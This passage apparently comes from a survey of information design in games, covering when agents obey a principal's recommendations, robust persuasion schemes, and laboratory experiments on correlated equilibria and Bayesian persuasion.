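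That assumption is sufficient by the usual argument for merging signals. To show that it is necessary, Whitmeyer constructs a game with two agents and two actions. The state determines each agent's target action and which agent is the "leader". The names "leader" and "follower" are added here. The table gives the payoffs when the principal's best payoff is 1 and the payoff it wants to avoid is 0.

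| Leader's action | Follower's action | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Target | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Target | Other | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |
| Other | Target | −1 | −2 | −1/2 |
| Other | Other | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The principal gets 1 for certain only if both agents choose their targets. It can recommend the targets, but two actions allow only two possible recommendations, so a recommendation that names an agent's target cannot also reveal its role. Each agent then thinks it is equally likely to be the leader or the follower. Averaged over the roles, an agent gets 0 if both choose their targets, 0 if both choose the other action, and −1 if only one chooses its target. It is therefore also an equilibrium for both agents to disobey, which gives the principal 0.

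If the principal also announces who leads, the leader gains by choosing the target, whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out, so it chooses the target as well. There is no other equilibrium, so the principal always gets 1.

An agent who expects the other to comply would choose the target in either role, so knowing the role serves only to rule out the bad equilibrium. Merging the signals discards that information. A principal who averages the best and worst payoffs would value the plain recommendations at 1/2 and the fuller announcement at 1. Whitmeyer extends the game to any finite set of payoffs, which covers every other rule.

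The theorem concerns all games at once. It does not show that naming actions fails in any particular game, or how much a cautious principal typically loses.

Without a hidden state, however, a principal who plans for the worst also loses nothing by using recommendations. Agents can always ignore the messages and play a Nash equilibrium, so no scheme can raise the principal's worst payoff above that of the worst Nash equilibrium, and recommending that equilibrium achieves this limit.

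Some principals between the two extremes do lose. Whitmeyer's proof builds on a game that Ray published in 2002, in which two agents each choose x or y. Each prefers x if the other's probability of choosing x is below 3/4, and y if it is above. A mediator recommends x to both with probability 1/8. Each of the two ways of recommending x to one agent and y to the other has probability 7/16.

Obeying and disobeying the recommendations are both equilibria. If both agents obey, one who hears "x" expects the other to choose x with probability 2/9 and so chooses x. One who hears "y" knows that the other will choose x and so chooses y. If both agents do the opposite of what they hear, one who hears "x" expects the other to choose x with probability 7/9 and so chooses y. One who hears "y" expects the other to choose y and so chooses x. By adding a third agent, Whitmeyer obtains games in which a principal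 who averages the best and worst payoffs does strictly better with richer messages.

### Large populations that spread out

Naming actions is often enough when agents prefer to do what others are not doing. Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2026), in *Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games*, study populations so large that no single agent affects the outcome. They prove that if the potential is strictly concave in every state, every information structure leads to a unique equilibrium outcome. The result covers drivers choosing between parallel roads and firms deciding whether to enter a market where more output lowers the price.

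In one of their examples, the price is 1 minus the share of firms that enter, and production costs each entrant 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. Under public signals, firms enter until expected profit is zero. The best private scheme divides the firms into four equal groups and invites three groups, chosen at random, when the cost is 0, and one group when it is 1.

An invited firm believes the cost is low with probability 0.9, so it expects a profit of 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.2. A firm without an invitation considers the two costs equally likely, so it expects zero profit from entering and stays out. Total expected profit is 0.125. The principal needs no queue, because a firm that expected others to ignore their invitations would find entering more attractive.

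If the potential is concave but not strictly concave, as it can be when drivers choose whole routes, there may be several equilibria, but all give the same total payoff. The result does not extend to games with some complementarity. In another example from Koessler and colleagues, a platform becomes more valuable to its users until half the population has joined, then less valuable as more join. A safe alternative gives a payoff of 1. Private invitations raise the average payoff from 1 to 4/3 if users accept them. But an empty platform is worth nothing, so nobody joining is still an equilibrium.

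### Promised signals when agents can reconsider

With complementarities, a queue still leaves a gap, which in the investment game is the difference between 2.45 and 2.5. In the dynamic game of Koh and colleagues, promising public signals if too many agents stop acting closes the corresponding gap.

The principal's target for the share of agents who act is the path that share would follow if everyone switched to acting at their first opportunity. The principal releases a signal only if the actual share falls below the target by more than a set tolerance. Bad news lowers the posterior only halfway towards the level at which acting is no longer worthwhile even if everyone else switches to it.

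This limit on bad news makes the promise credible. A signal that could prove the state to be bad would give the largest chance of a rise in confidence. But if agents stopped acting, the principal would not want to risk sending it, because no later signal could bring them back after conclusive bad news. After the milder bad news, the principal can still use the same policy.

The gap closes between the best and worst equilibria of the dynamic game. Whether the outcome matches the favoured equilibrium of the one-shot game depends on what agents are doing at the start. In a version of the investment game with many firms and a bonus of 0.1 times the share of firms that invest, the promise can sustain investment at any posterior above 0.6 if all firms are already investing. This is the same threshold as in the favoured equilibrium.

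If no firm is investing at first, a firm that starts investing must wait for others to get their chance to switch. If firms are patient, the share of investors averages one half over the period before a firm can next revise its choice. Investment then requires a posterior of about 0.633, the same as under the ordered scheme. Impatient firms require a higher posterior.

If the posterior is too low, silence no longer sustains investment and the principal must send a signal immediately. For example, if all firms are investing but the posterior has fallen to 1/2, an immediate signal can raise it to just above 0.6 with probability 5/6 and otherwise reveal that the state is bad. If the principal waits, firms stop investing and the posterior needed to bring them back rises towards 0.633, so the best chance of restoring investment falls towards 0.79.

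Once investment is worthwhile, the promise alone is enough if the population is so large that random delays cancel out. With a finite number of agents, the share can fall below the target even if everyone complies, because some agents may wait a long time for an opportunity to switch. The principal then has to send signals occasionally, but Koh and colleagues show that the policy still closes the gap when the number of agents is large. Their main theorem assumes that all agents have the same payoffs.

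## Whether agents follow the recommendation: experiments and imperfect obedience

Every scheme so far assumes that agents will follow a recommendation if they expect to gain by it. Experimenters test this by paying volunteers according to the payoffs of a game and counting how often they follow the recommendations.

### Publicly assigned equilibria

The simplest tests have no hidden state. The experimenter publicly assigns an action to each person, who is free to ignore it. This line of work builds on van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio's *Credible assignments in coordination games* (1992). An assignment is credible if people follow it.

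In *Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game*, subjects played a stag hunt, which, like the game about two colleagues and a new system, has one equilibrium that pays both players more and another that is safer for a player who doubts the other player. Most subjects failed to reach the better equilibrium on their own. When the experimenter assigned it, most always reached it, even when the assignment was only "almost common knowledge". *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game* (2011) reports similar success in a game where one person's low effort hurts the whole group, as long as the groups stayed together from round to round.

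These results support the favoured-equilibrium assumption for public recommendations that would make everyone better off. Assignments are less reliable when each person is tempted to let the others do the work. *Credible assignments can improve efficiency in laboratory public goods games* (2005) reports difficulty in getting groups of four to follow an assignment to the efficient outcome, in which all contribute equally.

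In *Equilibrium selection in experimental games with recommended play*, Brandts and Macleod recommended actions to subjects in games with several Nash equilibria. In simple one-stage games, it mattered whether the recommended equilibrium was "perfect", meaning that it survives when players allow for a small chance of mistakes by others. Subjects also responded to payoffs they would receive only if someone departed from the recommendation. An ordinary persuasion constraint includes such payoffs only if the agent's own departure leads to them.

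### Private recommendations in chicken

Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, tested private recommendations in a version of chicken. Each driver gets 7 if both swerve and 0 if both go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets 3 and the other gets 9. Subjects played repeatedly against changing opponents and received recommendations in half the rounds. They knew which of four distributions the recommendations came from.

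| Recommendations | Both swerve | Only one swerves | Both go straight | Average payoff if obeyed | Is obeying an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 6.33 | Yes |
| "Nash" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | Yes |
| "Bad" | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.8 | Yes |
| "Very good" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 6.8 | No |

Without recommendations, subjects played roughly as the mixed equilibrium predicts, which gives each driver an expected payoff of 5.4. They were more likely to follow the "good" and "Nash" recommendations than the other two kinds. The "very good" recommendations fail because a driver told to swerve expects 8 from going straight and only about 6.6 from obeying. The "bad" recommendations satisfy every persuasion constraint, but they leave both drivers worse off than the mixed equilibrium does. Subjects sometimes disobeyed in every treatment.

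Duffy and Feltovich conclude that people typically follow private recommendations only if obeying is an equilibrium and pays more than the available Nash equilibria. This condition is less of a problem for a principal who wants high social welfare than for one whose aims conflict with the agents'.

Cason and Sharma's earlier experiment, *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, explains some of the disobedience. In their game, each driver gets 39 if both swerve and 3 if both go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets 9 and the other gets 48. A quarter of the time, their device recommended that both drivers swerve, and otherwise that only one did. If both obey, they average 31.1 each, compared with 28.5 if a public coin toss decides who swerves. According to Duffy and Feltovich, subjects obeyed about 80% of the time.

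The persuasion constraint for swerving has no slack in this device. A driver told to swerve expects 21 from either action if the other driver obeys. If the other disobeys a fifth of the time, going straight yields 22.8 and swerving yields 22.2, so the driver should disobey too. Cason and Sharma implemented the equilibrium when subjects played against robots that always obeyed, even if another person received the robot's earnings. They therefore attribute disobedience to doubt about the opponent's play, not to concern for the opponent's payoff.

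People also find it hard to design such devices. In *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light* (Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues, 2024), subjects had five attempts per game to design a device for two rational robots, and earned money only if the robots obeyed every recommendation. The best device was the equilibrium with the highest equal payoffs.

| Game | Subjects who found the best device |
|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 79% |
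| Matching pennies | 73% |
| Prisoners' dilemma | 37% |
| Chicken (two versions) | 18% and 30% |

In chicken, more than 90% of subjects found some device that the robots obeyed, but most recommended mutual swerving less often than they could have. In the prisoners' dilemma, many kept recommending cooperation, although no device can make a rational robot cooperate there.

Anufriev and colleagues also review what affects whether people follow recommendations, including trust in the other players, whether the recommendations are public, whether they name actions directly, and how equal the payoffs are. *Coordination via correlation* studies how people learn to use a correlation device in the battle of the sexes.

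### Persuading one person

In the experiments so far, the principal has no information that the agents lack. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2017; published in full in 2022) tested a game like that of the prosecutor and the judge. The 384 subjects played 25 paid rounds, with a new partner each time.

An urn contains one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver wins $2 for guessing the colour of the drawn ball, and the sender wins $2 if the receiver guesses red. The sender chooses a signalling scheme, which the receiver sees. The sender's best scheme always says "red" when the ball is red and says it half the time when the ball is blue. A receiver who hears "red" is then indifferent between guessing red and guessing blue.

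Senders who could fully commit said "red" for 74% of red balls and 44% of blue ones. On average, a "red" message was therefore correct only 46% of the time, slightly too low to persuade a rational receiver.

Fréchette and colleagues used the correlation between the ball's colour and the receiver's guess to measure how much information got through. It should have been 0.50 but was 0.21. If the receivers had used Bayes' rule perfectly, it would have been 0.34, so the senders' choices account for slightly more than half of the shortfall. Most receivers guessed red only when its probability was above some personal threshold. Receivers also reacted to the wording itself, and at the same posterior were 15 percentage points less likely to guess red if the message was "blue".

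In another treatment, the receiver needed to be 75% sure before guessing red. Senders provided somewhat more information, as the theory predicts, but the correlation between ball and guess stayed at 0.20, far below the predicted 0.79.

### Public against private signals in the investment game

Ziegler (2023), in *Persuading an audience*, tested Bergemann and Morris's investment game with 432 people online and 360 in laboratories. The two states were equally likely. In the version with complementarity, not investing always paid 170 points. In the good state, investing paid 210 if both players invested and 180 if only one did. In the bad state, these payoffs were 100 and 70.

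In the first experiment, a computer sent the recommendations, and the subjects knew the scheme. In the good state the computer always recommended investing, and in the bad state it did so at one of three rates. The table shows the public schemes in the game with complementarity. The last two columns follow from the payoffs.

| Scheme | Chance of "invest" in the bad state | Expected gain from obeying "invest" if the other player obeys | How often the other player must obey to make obeying worthwhile |
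|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 19% | 22 points | 25% |
| Optimal | 48% | 4 points | 86% |
| Aggressive | 71% | −6 points | Impossible |

Across all versions of the game, obedience was highest under the cautious schemes, about 13 percentage points lower under the optimal ones and 24 points lower under the aggressive ones. Subjects still followed 66% of the recommendations from aggressive schemes, counting those not to invest. Obedience therefore changed in the direction the persuasion constraints predicted, but it did not drop abruptly where the gain from obeying reached zero.

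Ziegler's estimates imply that subjects followed roughly three-quarters of the public recommendations under the optimal scheme with complementarity. This is below the 86% needed to make investing worthwhile, so a player who knew how often others obeyed would have been right not to invest. The optimal schemes recommended investment more often than the cautious ones but did not lead to more investment. With complementarity, they led to about 4 percentage points less, a weakly significant difference.

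With complements, public signals produced 9 percentage points more investment than private ones, compared with a predicted 3. With substitutes, private signals were predicted to have an advantage of about 4 points, but there was no significant difference. Subjects were about 5 points more likely to follow a public recommendation than a private one with the same expected gain, and they expected others to do the same.

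Ziegler gives two explanations. First, private signals are more complicated because a player has to think about what the other may have heard, which makes behaviour noisier and obedience less attractive. Second, private signals treat people unequally. When the state was bad, a player told to invest later learned that the other had been told not to. Players who had this experience invested less afterwards, but those who received equally bad advice in public, along with their partner, did not.

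In the second experiment, people took the principal's role and earned money for each player who invested. They chose public signals 55% of the time, and more often with complementarity. Their median choice was the optimal scheme, but on average they were too aggressive because they underestimated how much obedience would fall.

Public information can also backfire, as it did at first in the laboratory experiment on congestion. Ziegler cites a field study by Kapoor and Magesan in which traffic-light countdown timers visible to everyone led to more accidents.

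### Advice for the good of the group

The principal in Ziegler's experiments wanted investment, regardless of its effect on the players. Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol (2024), in *For the 'Greater Good'*, tested private recommendations that maximise social welfare. They recruited 2,600 people online and put them in groups of four, with two places at option A and two at option B. The computer put the members of each group in a random order and gave each their preferred option if it still had a place.

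Option A was worth 300 points to everyone. In the first scenario, option B was worth 100, 300 or 500 points, with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%. In the second, each of these values was 100 points lower. One set of groups learned what B was worth to each member, and another received no further information. In a third set, the computer recommended the allocation with the highest total payoff and told each member only the option recommended to them.

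In the first scenario, both options are worth 300 on average. The computer recommends B to the members who value it most, so someone told to choose B should expect it to be worth about 374, and someone told to choose A should expect B to be worth about 226. Everyone should therefore expect to gain about 74 points by obeying. In theory the group reaches its highest possible payoff, but in practice 74% obeyed.

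In the second scenario, B is worth about 274 to someone told to choose it, which is still less than A. A rational and selfish person would ignore a recommendation to choose B, but 38% followed it. When the computer recommended A, 95% obeyed.

| Average total payoff per group | Full information | Private recommendations | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scenario | 1,278 | 1,262 | 1,195 |
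| Second scenario | 1,077 | 1,031 | 1,010 |

In the first scenario, recommendations did better than no information but no better than full information. In the second, they did significantly worse than full information and not significantly better than no information.

Few participants gave altruism as a reason for obeying a recommendation against their own interest. Those who had made mistakes in a quiz about the rules were more likely to follow a recommendation that was bad for them. About 63% of participants failed at least one quiz question. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that simplicity deserves more attention in the design of recommendation schemes. They tested only private recommendations, not public ones.

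### Exact best response and safety margins

An ordinary persuasion constraint allows the gain from complying to fall to zero. A more careful principal can require a gain of at least δ after every announcement:

Σ_θ μ(θ) φ(θ, a) [uᵢ(a, θ) − uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ, θ) − δ] ≥ 0.

The programme is still linear and the same size. In the investment game with x = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and z = 1.5, the constraint limits the probability of announcing "both invest" in the bad state to (0.6 − δ)/(0.9 + δ).

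The margin δ can be chosen to cover a given amount of doubt. If a firm thinks the other will ignore the announcement with probability q, its expected loss from missing the 0.1 bonus is 0.1q in every state, and a margin of δ = 0.1q offsets this loss.

| Chance that the other firm ignores the announcement | Margin δ | "Both invest" in the bad state | Welfare if both comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 2.50 |
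| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 2.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 2.45 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 2.40 |

The last row is the limit under worst-case selection. The margin costs little here because the complementarity is small.

Margins also protect against pessimistic beliefs and risk aversion. Ziegler's subjects underestimated the probability of the good state by about 8 percentage points after a recommendation to invest. Under the optimal public scheme with complementarity, this error turns the expected gain of 4 points from investing into a loss of about 4. Under the cautious scheme, it leaves a gain of about 14. Ziegler also offered subjects lotteries that had the same expected gains as the recommendations but involved no other player. Subjects accepted 86% of the lotteries that matched the cautious schemes and about 44% of those that matched the optimal ones.

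A margin in favour of obeying does not help agents who misunderstand the scheme. In Dasgupta and colleagues' first scenario, the gain from obeying was about a quarter of the safe payoff, but 26% of people still disobeyed.

The bi-criteria approximations assume that agents will accept a small loss, which is the opposite of adding a margin. Under Ziegler's aggressive schemes, many people accepted such a loss, but not reliably enough to assume that a whole group will.

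### An unknown prior

The persuasion constraints depend on the prior, so a principal who knows the prior only roughly can impose each constraint for every prior it considers possible. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (Probine, Karabag and Topcu, 2025) describes earlier work that takes this approach when agents lack information about the prior. The constraints are linear in the prior, so if the possible priors form a polytope, the principal only has to check its vertices.

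Suppose the good state in the investment game has a probability between 0.45 and 0.55. The lower end is the harder case and limits the probability of announcing "both invest" in the bad state to (2/3)(0.45/0.55), or about 0.55. If the true probability is 1/2, this limit lowers welfare from 2.5 to 2.43.

A principal who plays repeatedly can narrow the range of possible priors by recording how often each state occurs. Suppose the true probability is 1/2 and the agents know it. The observed frequency is typically off by about 0.05 after 100 rounds and 0.005 after 10,000. If the principal allows for an error twice that size, it loses about 0.13 per round after 100 rounds and 0.02 after 10,000. Welfare is therefore lower in the early rounds, while the principal is learning, and the method assumes that the prior does not change.

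Vurankaya and Topcu's algorithm for agents with a private source also allows for errors in its estimates when choosing a scheme. It does not learn separately about private messages that are very rare or nearly conclusive, because doing so would take too much effort.

### A scheme that agents must infer

Agents may not know the signalling scheme and may have only a record of past signals and the true state each time. Probine and colleagues study a single agent who uses this record to estimate the posterior after each signal, then chooses the action that looks best.

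Under the prosecutor's scheme, a "guilty" result means the defendant is guilty with probability exactly 1/2. Suppose the judge doesn't know this but has seen the truth in 20 earlier cases with a "guilty" result, and convicts if at least 10 of those defendants were guilty. By chance, fewer than 10 will often have been guilty, and the judge will then acquit. The prosecutor can reduce this risk by making the "guilty" result more reliable, but it will then occur less often.

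| True chance of guilt after "guilty" | How often the result is "guilty" | Chance that the judge's record supports conviction | Overall conviction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 59% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 87% | 44% |
| 0.7 | 43% | 98% | 42% |

Under the original scheme, the chance that the record supports conviction approaches 50% as the record grows, so the overall conviction rate falls towards 30%, the rate under full disclosure. With a posterior above 0.5, a longer record does help, and the prosecutor can use a smaller margin. With 200 earlier cases, a posterior of 0.55 gives a conviction rate of about 51%.

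Probine and colleagues prove a general bound on the principal's loss after k rounds, for payoffs between 0 and 1:

loss ≤ Σₛ √(P(s)/k) × ν(s)/d(s).

Here P(s) is the probability of signal s, ν(s) measures how uncertain the state remains after s, and d(s) is the distance from the posterior to the nearest belief at which the agent is indifferent. The loss is small if the posteriors are far from indifference and leave little uncertainty. Using fewer signals also helps, because the agent then sees each one more often. If signals are equally likely and otherwise alike, the bound grows with the square root of their number.

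An inferable scheme therefore reveals more than the principal would like. It is also harder to compute, because the principal has to average over all the records the agent might have seen, and the problem is no longer a linear programme. Probine and colleagues use approximate methods that are not guaranteed to find the best scheme. In an example about safety alerts, one of these methods produced a scheme with fewer signals than the standard one and made citizens' best actions more distinct. Their approach also requires the agent to learn the true state after every round, which is realistic for traffic but less so for criminal trials.

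### Commitment that sometimes fails

Fréchette and colleagues also weakened commitment in some treatments by giving the sender a 20% chance to secretly replace the message after seeing the ball. A sender with this opportunity should always say "red". To compensate, the committed scheme should say "red" for blue balls only 3/8 of the time instead of half. The overall probability of "red" for a blue ball is then still 0.8 × 3/8 + 0.2 = 1/2, so the sender loses nothing.

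This repair works as long as the commitment holds at least half of the time. Below that, a "red" message is too unreliable even if the committed scheme is completely honest.

In the laboratory, the correlation between the ball and the guess was 0.21 when commitment held 80% of the time, the same as with full commitment, and 0.09 when it held 20% of the time. Theory predicts a fall from 0.50 to 0, so the subjects' behaviour changed in the right direction but by much less than predicted.

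Weak commitment does more harm in the three-state dilemma, even though the principal there wants high social welfare. If the principal can secretly change the announcement 20% of the time, it will use those chances to say High in every state, including θ = −2. This uses up 0.6 of the surplus of 1 that the good state provides. The remaining 0.4 lets the principal say High at θ = 0 only 40% of the time, and welfare falls from about −2.7 to −3.7. If commitment holds less than 75% of the time, the agents never cooperate and welfare is −8.

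Another remedy is to make messages verifiable, so that the principal can stay silent but cannot lie. In theory, agents then treat silence as bad news, and a principal without commitment reveals the state. Fréchette and colleagues tested this rule with 20% commitment. The correlation between the ball's colour and the receiver's guess was 0.80, and receivers guessed red after 97% of "red" messages. When senders could say anything, the figures were 0.09 and 37%.

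The drawback is that the principal can no longer pool good and bad states. In the urn game, the sender can expect the receiver to guess red a third of the time instead of two-thirds. In the dilemma, welfare is about −4.7, the same as under full disclosure and still much better than the −8 when the principal can say anything.
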